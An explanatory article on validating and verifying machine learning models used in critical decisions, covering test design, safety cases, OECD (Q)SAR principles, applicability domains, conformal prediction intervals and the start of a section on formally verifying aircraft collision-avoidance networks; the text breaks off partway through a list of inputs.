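# Validating and Verifying Machine Learning Models for Critical Decisions, and What End Users Can Check

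## What developers must establish and what users must check

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers collect past cases, such as X-rays with their diagnoses or weather measurements with the weather that followed, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. Doctors, chemists, pilots and weather forecasters use these outputs when they make decisions that affect people's lives and health.

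Engineers normally test safety-critical software against a written specification of what each part must do. A learned model has no such specification for its inner workings. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report on using these models in systems such as self-driving cars and industrial robots, treats the training examples as the specification. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Confidence in the model must therefore come from evidence about how it behaves, which both the developer and the end user need. The developer trains the model, tests it and states how others may use it, and the end user decides whether to act on its output.

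The developer sets the requirements, trains the model, and then verifies and validates it, roughly in that order. If the model fails, the developer corrects or retrains it and tests it again. Once it passes, the developer states the permissible operating range, meaning the inputs, populations and conditions for which the evidence supports using the model. Users then receive predictions, ideally with explanations, and someone monitors the results in case the conditions of use change.

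### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a model meets its written requirements, while validation checks that it serves its intended purpose in the conditions where people will use it. The National Academies describe verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system.

A model can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose developers train a model to flag seriously ill patients from heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. The written requirement is to catch at least 90 per cent of the seriously ill, with false alarms for at most 10 per cent of everyone else. On 2,000 patients whose records were not used in training, the model catches 93 per cent with 6 per cent false alarms, so it passes verification. All the records came from adult wards. A hospital then installs the model in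 its emergency department, where a nurse enters the readings of a week-old baby. The model returns "low risk", even though the baby's heart rate of 70, ordinary for an adult, is dangerously slow for a newborn.

The verification was sound, but the requirement was faulty because it did not mention children. Repeating the test on 20,000 adults would only have made the 93 per cent more precise. Validation would find the gap because it starts from the people who actually come into an emergency department. A milder version of this problem has occurred with a real model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men, although doctors would use it for both sexes. In their view, the developers should have written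 a requirement for the balance of the sexes in the data.

The word "validation" causes confusion because its meaning varies between fields. In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers use during training to choose among candidate models and settings. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) contrasts this with software engineering, where validation means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. In medicine, external validation means measuring a finished model's performance on data from places or times not used to build it. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* (Goh, Kabir and colleagues, 2024), written for biomedical researchers, uses "validation data" for the data in the final test. A reported "validation accuracy" can therefore have been measured during model selection, in a final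 test or at another hospital, and the reader has to find out which.

External validation is strong evidence, but it covers less than validation does. A trial on a second hospital's adult wards would also have missed the baby. It does detect dependence on local quirks. Goh and colleagues describe batch effects, which are technical differences between sets of samples caused by different instruments, reagents or locations. If developers pool all their batches and split the pool at random, every batch's quirks appear in both halves, so a model that relies on them scores well until it is tested on a new batch.

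### Why a test set wears out

A test set is data that developers keep out of training and model selection so they can estimate how the model will perform on new cases. The estimate is fair only if the test set does not influence the model, and using it repeatedly allows it to.

Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the developers score each version on the same 100 test cases. Chance spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will score about 87 per cent on average. The developers pick that version and report 87. On new cases it scores 80. (Real versions of one model share many of their mistakes, which shrinks the inflation but doesn't remove it.)

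Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see the final test data will tend to find techniques that work around particular samples without fixing the general weakness, and therefore require three datasets. The development team trains and tunes the model on development data and compares candidate models on internal test data as often as it likes. The verification data stays hidden from the team and is used only when the team considers the model fit for release. The people who gather the verification data try to break the model with realistic but awkward combinations, such as fog, rain and ice on a road where another vehicle is approaching on the wrong side. Each failed attempt gives the developers some information about the verification data, so after enough rounds they need a fresh set.

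A test set can also be independent of the training data but too easy. DeepFam, a neural network that predicts a protein's function from its sequence, had a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. Goh and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of its test proteins were hard cases, meaning proteins with less than 30 per cent sequence identity to anything in the training data. Accuracy on these fell below 50 per cent, and they can make up 30 per cent or more of a newly sequenced genome. If 5 per cent of the test proteins were hard and accuracy on them was 50 per cent, accuracy on the easy proteins would be about 97 per cent. Overall accuracy on a genome with 30 per cent hard cases would then be roughly 83 per cent. Goh and colleagues want developers to report results separately for each level of difficulty, which would let users do this calculation for their own data.

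### From requirements to retraining

Ashmore and colleagues divide a model's life into four stages. In data management, developers collect, clean and label examples, and add artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In model verification, they measure the model's errors on data kept separate from the training data, and sometimes formally prove that the model has a stated mathematical property. In model deployment, engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, monitor it and update it.

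The stages form a loop. If training does not produce satisfactory performance, developers go back to data management. If the model fails verification, they go back to data management or model learning, depending on the kind of failure.

Calinescu and Paterson later developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) with colleagues at the University of York. AMLAS produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method has six stages. The first two set the scope of the safety claim and the requirements for the model, and the rest are the four described above. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

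The scoping stage defines what the car needs from its stop-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the video frames where one stands within 80 metres on the car's path, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The requirements stage translates these needs into a metric developers can compute, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 (a combined score for finding, labelling and locating objects in images). The detector must reach this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

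A gap like the one in the baby example can occur here, because the 0.90 figure applies to boxes drawn on images, while the safety requirement is about whether the car stops. AMLAS therefore includes a step to validate the requirements themselves, in which domain experts review them or a simulation shows what happens when a system meets them.

At the data stage, the available images come from Germany, so staff remove signs that British roads don't use. They also add synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare in the collection. The team then trains many candidates and picks one based on its balance of missed signs and false alarms. At verification, testers increase the fog until the score drops below 0.90 and compare that level with the fog the car is likely to meet. At deployment, the team also tests the detector inside the whole vehicle. The example is hypothetical, so it explains the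 reasoning but gives no evidence of how often a detector approved this way would miss a sign. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models such as image classifiers, and they exclude large language models.

Retraining means fitting a model again on new or corrected data. Hawkins and colleagues describe an image classifier that scores lower than expected on the internal test. The team finds that many of the misclassified images have bright sunlight, so it collects more sunny images. Unlike a bug fix in ordinary software, which can often be limited to the faulty lines, retraining can change the model's behaviour everywhere, including on cloudy images it used to classify correctly. The earlier test results therefore no longer automatically apply. If the developers of the illness model add children's records, they have to test it on adults again as well.

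Models still need retraining after release. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats military veterans or rural residents. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises. The National Academies propose that operators continually detect new kinds of input, collect data on them and retrain the model.

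### Stating the permissible operating range

Chemists call the range in which a model may be used its applicability domain, and they have methods for calculating whether a compound lies inside it. In aviation and automated driving, this range is called the operational design domain.

Some operating ranges are easy to state and enforce. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that its developers intend only for daylight. When the car measures light below the limit, it hands control back to the driver. Harder cases need a second learned model to judge whether an input is familiar, and that model also makes mistakes. Developers can test the second model on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, but the National Academies point out that the resulting error rate is valid only if those inputs resemble the unexpected ones that will occur in use, which nobody can check before deployment.

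The fullest short list of what should accompany a model's output comes from geology. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, write about underground carbon dioxide storage, geothermal energy and hydrogen storage, where data are sparse and mistakes can be irreversible. At Pohang in South Korea, fluid injection for a geothermal project triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in 2017. Their decision-readiness checklist has eight points:

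1. Name the decision that the output informs, such as a maximum injection rate.
2. Describe the uncertainty, with evidence that any stated probabilities match what happens.
3. Declare the physical constraints, and treat violations as alarms.
4. State the range of data, geology and operating conditions that the evidence covers, and detect inputs outside it.
5. Report stress tests, including sensor failures and changed conditions.
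6. Keep an audit trail from each output back to its data, model version and human approvals.
7. Say who can override the model, and what happens when it abstains (that is, gives no prediction).
8. Document how the output leads to action.

Menke and colleagues report no trial of this proposal. It covers the operating range and uncertainty well. None of its eight points requires an explanation of an individual prediction, and the audit trail comes closest to providing one.

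### The user's three checks

The end user usually cannot retrain the model or repeat its tests, but can check whether the case lies inside the permissible operating range, whether the explanation is sound, and whether the prediction is believable. Each check depends on something the developer has to supply. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson make this part of the developer's job in *Verification of the learned model*, where they say the verification result should contain enough information for potential users to judge whether the model suits their application, with its limitations and assumptions clearly identified.

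For the range check, users need limits stated in terms they can observe. The nurse would have stopped at once if the limit had read "adults aged 18 and over", but "inputs similar to the training distribution" would not have helped her. When a person can't see the relevant difference, such as a subtle change in a scanner's settings, the system has to detect it and abstain. If users have enough cases of their own, Goh and colleagues advise them to also run the model on a fresh batch and compare the result with the reported performance.

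An explanation is information given with a prediction about why the model produced it or what supports it. Explanations can expose a model that is right for bad reasons. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. An engineer can discover this by looking at which parts of the image drove the answer. But a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right. If the patient is a newborn, "Heart rate 70, within the normal range" is wrong, but a nurse will notice only if she knows what is normal for a newborn. A list of important factors can also look sensible and explain very little, so Goh and colleagues recommend comparing a model's chosen features with random ones. If 900 out of 1,000 random sets of genes predict an outcome better than the chosen set, the chosen genes explain very little. Users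 therefore need evidence from the developer that the explanation reflects what the model computes. Experiments are then needed to determine whether explanations help people catch errors.

In the prediction check, the user compares the output with everything else they know, such as the patient's appearance, a second instrument's reading or the laws of physics. For this check, the developer must also report the model's uncertainty accurately. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A prediction interval is a range built to contain the true answer with a stated frequency. Menke and colleagues give the example of 90 per cent intervals that contain only 60 per cent of the measured pressures. An operator who trusted those intervals would expect one measurement in ten to fall outside them, but four in ten would. Some methods guarantee a stated coverage only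 across all cases together, so coverage can still be poor in a particular operating regime. Users therefore need calibration results for conditions like their own.

The user also needs to know how common the condition was in the test set. Goh and colleagues warn that accuracy on an artificially balanced test set can differ completely from accuracy in real use. For example, a model might catch 90 per cent of ill patients and give false alarms for 10 per cent of healthy ones. In a test set where half the patients are ill, 90 per cent of its alarms are correct, but this falls to about 8 per cent on a ward where one patient in a hundred is ill. A nurse can work out the figure for her own ward only if the developer publishes both error rates and she knows roughly what proportion of her patients are ill.

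## Predicting chemical toxicity: checks on the model and on each prediction

A (quantitative) structure–activity relationship model, or (Q)SAR, predicts a property of a chemical, such as whether it causes mutations, from the structure of its molecules. The brackets show that the name covers two kinds of model. A SAR is a rule that links part of a molecule to an effect, for example a reactive group that tends to damage DNA, which toxicologists call a structural alert. A QSAR is a statistical model that calculates the effect from descriptors, which are numbers describing the molecule, such as its molecular weight or a measure of how the substance divides between oil and water.

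Regulators accept some of these predictions in place of laboratory tests. One reason is that toxicity tests are too slow and expensive to cover all the chemicals that need screening, as Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) point out in *ToxLens*. Predictions can also replace some animal experiments, which was one aim of *KnowTox*, a prediction system from 2020.

Models also predict fairly well whether a chemical causes mutations. The standard laboratory method, the Ames test, exposes bacteria to a chemical and looks for mutants. Its results vary somewhat between runs, and the UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026) cites evidence that most models that predict Ames results have an error comparable to this variation. It also cites a review that found models unreliable for other kinds of genetic damage, such as broken chromosomes.

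Whether regulators accept a prediction therefore depends on the property being predicted. ICH M7, an international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines, covers only predictions of Ames results. It requires two models, one built from expert rules and one from statistics, so that one may catch a mutagen the other misses. REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, also permits (Q)SAR results, and its first condition is that the model is scientifically valid.

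### Five principles for the model

In 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of industrialised countries, agreed on what "valid" should mean here. A model offered to regulators should come with five things:

1. A defined endpoint, meaning the exact property the model predicts and the kind of test that measures it.
2. An unambiguous algorithm, described well enough for someone else to reproduce the predictions.
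3. A stated applicability domain.
4. Suitable performance figures. These show how well the model fits its training data, how stable it is, and how well it predicts chemicals that played no part in building it (its predictivity).
5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible. This is an account of the chemistry or biology that connects the structure to the effect.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without the model's domain. Developers should measure performance inside the domain they have declared, and performance is generally better in a narrower domain. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on one family of alcohols may be less useful to a regulator than one with 85 per cent accuracy on most industrial chemicals.

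Experts also disagree about how to measure predictivity on new chemicals. While the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) was being drafted, some members of the expert group asked for guidance on this. The OECD left it out because there was no scientific consensus, and because the framework is mainly for regulators, while validating models is the developer's job. *Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (Gissi, 2023), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, lists a technical annex on the subject as future work.

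A model's test score depends heavily on how the developer chooses the test chemicals. If they are a random sample of the available data, many will be close relatives of training chemicals, which raises the score as the easy test proteins did for DeepFam. Strømme and colleagues grouped similar molecules into clusters and kept each cluster entirely in training or entirely in testing, much as weather researchers withhold whole classes of events. They compared this method with three other ways of dividing the data and did not claim that theirs was best in general. Two developers can therefore both satisfy the fourth principle and still report accuracy figures that can't be fairly compared, because they divided their data differently.

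### Four principles for each prediction

Once regulators had used (Q)SAR results for some years, they found that a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction. An accuracy of 90 per cent describes a whole set of test chemicals. It does not show whether the substance in a particular application resembles them, or whether the applicant typed in the right structure. In 2023 the OECD therefore added four principles for judging each prediction:

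1. The input should be correct.
2. The substance should be within the applicability domain.
3. The prediction should be reliable.
4. The outcome should be fit for the regulatory purpose.

Choosing the correct input takes care. A commercial product may contain several constituents and impurities, so a prediction for the main ingredient alone can be correct for that molecule but wrong for the product. Developers also often convert salts to a standard form before training, and a user who skips this step gives the model a different kind of input from the one its developers tested.

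To judge whether a prediction is reliable, the assessor repeats it if possible and checks the model's overall accuracy. The assessor then checks whether the substance resembles those in the training set, how well the model predicts similar substances, whether known chemistry supports the prediction, and whether other models or measurements agree with it. Similar substances from outside the training set provide a better test because the model was not fitted to their values.

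A reliable prediction can still be unsuitable for a regulatory decision. If a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and the model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, the regulator can't tell whether the true value is above or below the limit. The model may also predict a slightly different property from the one in the regulation. A chemical's primary half-life is the time it takes for half of it to change into other substances, while its ultimate half-life is the time it takes for half of it to break down completely. The OECD considers models of primary half-life unfit for assessing ultimate half-life because the first breakdown products may persist.

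### Who fills in which form

The developer describes the model in a (Q)SAR Model Reporting Format, organised around the five principles. The user, typically a toxicologist at the company that wants to sell the substance, runs the model and completes a (Q)SAR Prediction Reporting Format. This report identifies the substance, the software version and the exact input, then covers the domain, reliability and purpose. An assessor at the regulator checks the two reports against a Model Checklist and a Prediction Checklist. The user may fill in draft checklists to save the assessor time.

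The end user's job is split between the toxicologist, who gathers the evidence, and the assessor, who decides whether to rely on the prediction. The assessor can reuse a completed Model Checklist when another company submits a prediction from the same model for the same regulatory purpose, but each substance needs a new Prediction Checklist.

For every item in the Prediction Checklist, the assessor records whether the prediction fulfils it, how much weight it carries, and how uncertain that judgement is. Gissi gives examples of the grades:

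| Item | Low uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the input, for a model that takes a structure and, optionally, an oil–water measure | The user supplies both | The user supplies only the structure | The user supplies only a registry number, and it is unclear which structure it refers to |
| Applicability domain | The software places the substance fully inside and clearly explains why | The software places it fully inside, but the calculation is unclear | The substance is mostly inside, but the model does not know some of its fragments |
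| Similar substances, for an amine with eight carbon atoms | The model predicts related amines with six to ten carbons well | The model predicts related amines with three to six carbons well | The model misclassifies one of the related amines with six to ten carbons |
| Match with the required property, here a fish toxicity test under an OECD guideline | The model predicts the result of that test | The model predicts the result after 96 hours, but the fish species is unknown | The documentation mentions only acute toxicity to fish |

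An item gets high uncertainty by default if the prediction does not fulfil it or the user has not documented it. The overall grade is roughly the worst grade among the items with high weight, and the OECD suggests accepting predictions with low or medium overall uncertainty. Suppose a prediction has low uncertainty on every item except the one in the last row, where the documentation mentions only "acute toxicity to fish". If the assessor gives that item high weight, the prediction has high uncertainty overall and the assessor should reject it. An authority that only wants to decide which of 10,000 chemicals to test first might reasonably give the item less weight and use the prediction.

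These grades are structured expert judgement. "Low uncertainty" does not correspond to a specific probability that the prediction is right, and the OECD set no numerical thresholds for fulfilling an item, partly because scientists have not agreed on any. Two assessors could grade the same prediction differently, but the form would show where they disagreed.

Companies often submit several predictions for one substance. The 2024 second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* added a form for reporting the combined result, the (Q)SAR Result Reporting Format. If independent models agree, the combined result can be less uncertain than each prediction alone, but only if the models have different weaknesses. Two models that both lack data on chemicals similar to the substance don't make up for each other's gaps. How to combine predictions also depends on the property being predicted.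 The main ingredient usually matters most for a mixture's water solubility, but a small amount of a mutagenic impurity can make the whole substance mutagenic.

### Inside, outside and near the edge

If a substance is clearly inside the domain and none of the developer's stated limitations apply, the assessor goes on to the reliability questions. If it is clearly outside, the OECD advises stopping there unless the user can justify going on, for example because a laboratory test is technically impossible and the regulator still needs a number. If the substance is near the boundary, or the developer's definition doesn't settle where it belongs, the assessor uses the reliability assessment to decide.

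A prediction for a substance outside the model's official domain becomes more credible if chemists have since measured similar substances and the model predicts them well, even though the domain has not changed.

Medicines regulators less often treat being outside the domain as decisive. Under ICH M7, when one of the two models cannot classify an impurity because the impurity is outside its domain, experts may review the structure and still conclude that it is not a concern. The guideline's reasoning is that chemists understand DNA-reactive structures well, so the models probably cover any mutagenic structure. This argument would be much weaker for an effect whose chemistry is poorly understood.

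### How to compute an applicability domain

The OECD does not prescribe a method for drawing the boundary. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) presents free software with 11 methods. Three common methods are the bounding box, nearest-neighbour distance and leverage.

A bounding box is defined by the smallest and largest value of each descriptor in the training set. A new substance is inside the box if all its descriptors fall within these ranges. The method is easy to explain, and engineers use similar ranges as limits on sensor values, as a later section on a helicopter weight estimator describes. However, it checks each descriptor separately, so it misses unusual combinations of values.

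Nearest-neighbour methods compare a new substance with the training chemicals most like it. Chemists often use the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of small substructures that two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It runs from 0 to 1. *ERβ-Score*, a model for finding drugs that act on an oestrogen receptor, scores each compound by its similarity to its five nearest training compounds. Its developers set the threshold at 0.2419 because 5 per cent of the training compounds scored below that value.

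Leverage measures how far a substance is from the centre of the training set while allowing for correlations between descriptors. The formula is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where x is the list of the new substance's descriptors and X is the table of descriptors for the training set. A common warning threshold is

h* = 3(p + 1)/n

for p descriptors and n training chemicals. The average leverage in the training set is (p + 1)/n if the model includes a constant term, so a substance is outside when its leverage is more than three times the average. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* uses this rule for a model of chemicals that may interfere with thyroid hormones.

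A model might use two descriptors, molecular weight and an oil–water score, and be trained on 100 chemicals. Their weights run from 100 to 500, with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Their scores run from 0 to 6, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Heavier molecules in this set are usually oilier, and the correlation between the descriptors is 0.9.

A new substance has a weight of 450 and a score of 0.75. Both values are within the training ranges, so the substance passes the bounding-box check. But it is heavy and prefers water, a combination that is almost absent from the training set. In standard deviations from the mean, its descriptors are a = 1.5 and b = −1.5. With two standardised descriptors and correlation r, the leverage formula becomes

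h = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (n(1 − r²)) = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / (100 × 0.19) = 0.45

The threshold is 3 × (2 + 1)/100 = 0.09, so the leverage is five times the limit and the substance is outside. A different substance with the same weight and a score of 5.25 is just as far from the mean on each descriptor, but it follows the training pattern. Its leverage is (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25)/19, or about 0.02, and it is inside. (Including the constant term would add 0.01 to both leverages and change neither result.)

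Leverage can miss gaps in the training data that a nearest-neighbour check would detect. For example, if the training set consisted of one group of small molecules and one group of large ones, a medium-sized molecule would be near the centre and have low leverage, even though no training chemical resembled it.

The cut-off matters as much as the method. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) describes 18,992 computer-generated molecules for which a model predicted a probability above 99 per cent. With a similarity threshold of 0.2465, taken from the training data, 93.0 per cent of them were inside the domain, but with a threshold of 0.40 only 55.7 per cent were. "Inside the domain" therefore means little unless the developer explains how they drew the boundary. It is also no evidence that a substance is safe, since 81.1 per cent of the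 dangerously reactive compounds identified in the study were inside.

### Errors on both sides of the boundary

Strømme and colleagues developed ToxLens, a model that predicts 11 toxicity-related properties. They divided its test chemicals into four groups by similarity to the closest training chemical and measured the model's AUROC in each. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen active chemical a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. From the least similar group to the most similar, the average AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.13 to 0.08. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for one oestrogen-receptor property but changed only modestly for the Ames test. The developers warn against treating similarity as a rule about individual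 molecules.

*Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* compares a model's errors inside and outside its domain. The model predicts how readily a compound passes from the blood into the brain. It uses 40 descriptors and 740 training compounds, which gives a leverage threshold of 0.1662. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.435 log units for the 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for the 13 outside it. On a base-10 scale, these errors correspond to factors of about 2.7 and 9.

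This comparison makes the domain check look better than it is. Only nine of the 13 compounds were outside the domain because of their leverage. The other four had ordinary structures, but the researchers placed them outside because the model's errors on them exceeded three standard deviations. Nobody can apply that criterion to a new compound, because it requires the compound's measured toxicity.

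If the standard deviation in question is the typical error over all 212 compounds, about 0.48, each of the four errors was larger than 1.45. The nine structurally unusual compounds would then have a typical error of at most 0.63. With the four moved back inside, the typical error inside would be at least 0.48. If this rough calculation is right, the user's check still separates better predictions from worse ones, but the error outside is at most about a third larger than the error inside, whereas the published figures suggest that it is more than double.

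Most wrong predictions can also fall inside the domain, because most substances do. *Odor-Sight*, a model that predicts whether a compound has an odour, made 35 errors on 380 test compounds inside its domain (9 per cent) and 6 on 40 outside it (15 per cent). A user who rejected every prediction outside the domain would have avoided 6 errors, but lost 34 correct predictions and still accepted 35 wrong ones. *Beyond Heuristics* (Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues, 2026) names some causes of errors inside a domain, including noisy training data and activity cliffs, where a small change in structure produces a large change in effect.

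A model's own confidence can also help users judge a prediction. *Methodological Challenges in the Application of QSAR Models for Chemical Prioritization* tested a model of whether pollutants activate a receptor called AhR. The model was 90 per cent accurate on outside data when the researchers excluded predictions marked as unreliable because of their probabilities, and 72.5 per cent accurate when they included them. Such a mark helps a user decide whether to disregard a prediction, but it does not show how far a numerical prediction may be from the true value.

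### Prediction intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a model's past errors into a prediction interval. It works with any model and does not require retraining. Suppose a model predicts the concentration of a chemical that kills half the fish in a test, on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The developer also has a calibration set of 99 chemicals with measured values, none of which the developer used to build the model. The method then has four steps:

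1. Run the model on all 99 chemicals and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For 90 per cent coverage, take the 90th smallest. In general, with n calibration errors, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new chemical, the interval is the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the new chemical is the same kind of case as the 99 calibration chemicals, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted by size. In 90 of those ranks, its error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, so the interval contains the true value. This holds for any error distribution and even for a bad model, though a bad model's larger errors make the intervals wider.

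If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 and the model predicts 1.5 for a new chemical, the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.3, or from about 5 to 200 milligrams per litre. A regulator whose limit is 1 milligram per litre can use this result because the whole interval is above the limit. If the limit is 10, the interval includes values above and below it, so the regulator needs a laboratory test.

These intervals all have the same width. Jeliazkova and colleagues use an adaptive version, in which a second model estimates the likely error for each chemical. The method divides each calibration error by that chemical's estimated error, ranks the ratios, and multiplies the chosen ratio by the new chemical's estimated error to get the margin on either side of the prediction. If the chosen ratio is 2, a chemical with an estimated error of 0.2 gets an interval of plus or minus 0.4, and one with an estimated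 error of 0.6 gets plus or minus 1.2.

For a yes-or-no property, the output is a set of labels. Each calibration score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. If the chosen score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A chemical with a 90 per cent probability of being toxic gets the set "toxic", while one with 60 per cent gets "toxic or non-toxic". The second set amounts to abstaining, so the user should send the chemical for testing. In ToxLens, which uses a similar procedure with a target of 95 per cent, 79.6 per cent of chemicals got both labels for acute oral toxicity, but none did for one oestrogen-receptor property.

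The guarantee holds only on average over many chemicals. If 80 per cent of the chemicals are familiar, coverage could be 95 per cent for those and 70 per cent for the rest, and overall coverage would still be 90 per cent.

Conformal prediction also requires exchangeability, which means that the new chemical could just as well have been one of the calibration chemicals. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, note that this condition often fails in practice. *Conformal Drug Property Prediction with Density Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains that drug designers look for molecules outside the small collections that laboratories have measured. The mix of molecules therefore changes, although the laws linking structure to toxicity stay the same. If errors follow a normal distribution and are twice as large for the new molecules, a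 fixed-width interval designed to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time will contain it only about 59 per cent of the time. The KnowTox team ran into this problem when their confidence intervals were reliable in internal tests but not on an external set of compounds.

Jeliazkova and colleagues applied the adaptive method to more than 100 models from VEGA, a free toxicity-prediction platform. For the numerical models, coverage was 88.8 per cent among chemicals with a low score on VEGA's applicability index and 99.2 per cent among those with a high score. They take this as evidence that the intervals remain useful even when the applicability index is low. The result is encouraging, but the data included chemicals used to train the VEGA models, and models usually make smaller errors on those, so coverage for new chemicals with low scores could be worse.

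They then ran 44 of the models on about 500,000 chemicals from a US Environmental Protection Agency inventory. Just over half of the 22 million predictions had a very low applicability score, and only 1.8 per cent had a high one. The intervals in the very low group were on average 47 per cent as wide as the range of training values. Wide intervals are an appropriate warning, but the model that sets their width was trained on the same familiar chemicals, so it can also be wrong about unfamiliar ones. The researchers treated the true values as unavailable, so the study can't show how often the intervals contained them.

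One partial remedy is to give more weight to the calibration chemicals that resemble the new ones. Barber and colleagues prove that suitable weights reduce the loss of coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports better coverage when the weights are based on how common each range of the property is among the new chemicals. Weighting can't help much if nothing in the calibration set resembles the new substance, but researchers can also measure more chemicals. Earlier work cited in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) found that coverage worsened over time unless researchers updated the calibration set with compounds closer to the new ones.

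The developer's choices can also invalidate the guarantee. Strømme and colleagues used the same data to select their model and calibrate its prediction sets, so they describe 95 per cent as a target and claim no formal guarantee. A user therefore needs to know which chemicals were in the calibration set and what else the developer used them for.

### Testing the explanation against known chemistry

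A mechanistic interpretation is an explanation that a chemist can check without knowing how the model works internally. Many skin sensitisers (chemicals that cause skin allergies) act by binding to proteins in the skin. If a model predicts that a substance is not a sensitiser, but a chemist knows that it binds to proteins, the OECD expects the user to explain the contradiction before relying on the prediction. The same applies if the body is known to convert a harmless-looking substance into a hazardous one.

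Checking a prediction against the known mechanism of toxicity can catch errors that the domain check misses, since a protein-binding substance may closely resemble the training chemicals. It is especially useful for negative predictions from models based on structural alerts. Such a model may return "no alert" because the molecule is harmless, or because nobody has written a rule for one of its fragments. A chemist who sees a reactive group that the rules don't cover can tell that the negative result is weak evidence. The check is not available for effects whose mechanism is unknown, which is why the OECD asks for a mechanistic interpretation only "if possible".

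The OECD also asks developers to state whether they chose the mechanism before building the model or worked it out afterwards. A mechanism worked out afterwards deserves more suspicion, because people can often think of a plausible mechanism for descriptors that an algorithm selected by chance.

Some models highlight the atoms that contributed most to a prediction. Strømme and colleagues tested ToxLens's highlights by blanking out the highlighted atoms in its input and comparing the effect with that of blanking out random fragments of the same size from the same molecule. A fragment passed if blanking it out lowered the predicted probability by at least 0.10 and by at least 0.05 more than the average for the random fragments, and if the result met a loose test of statistical significance. They found 44 recurring types of fragment with at least one passing case.

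One passing case is a weak requirement. The test also shows only that the model relies on the fragment, which could be toxic or just common among the toxic chemicals in the training set. Strømme and colleagues therefore call the fragments hypotheses. A chemist still has to judge whether the fragment could plausibly cause the effect.

The Committee on Mutagenicity recommends expert review of all predictions of genetic damage, and describes how a reviewer can find a false alarm. A model may predict that a substance is mutagenic because it resembles mutagenic chemicals in the training data, even though those chemicals all contain a reactive group that the substance lacks. A second model may make the same mistake for the same reason, so agreement between the two does not rule it out. The Committee cites a 2021 study in which expert review overturned 75 per cent of out-of-domain results and more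 than 90 per cent of equivocal ones. These figures measure how often experts replaced an unclear result with their own conclusion. Establishing whether the review caught errors would also require comparing the experts' conclusions with laboratory tests.

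## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

A toxicity model's accuracy is measured on a sample of test chemicals, and the next chemical may differ from all of them. For some small neural networks, developers can prove that the output has a stated property for every input in a region. Computer scientists call this formal verification. Since 2017 they have often tested their methods on a set of experimental networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

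### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the aircraft that carries it with one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second) and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

The designers calculated the best advisory in advance for many situations and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks as an early prototype.

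Seven inputs describe a situation:

- the distance to the intruder, ρ
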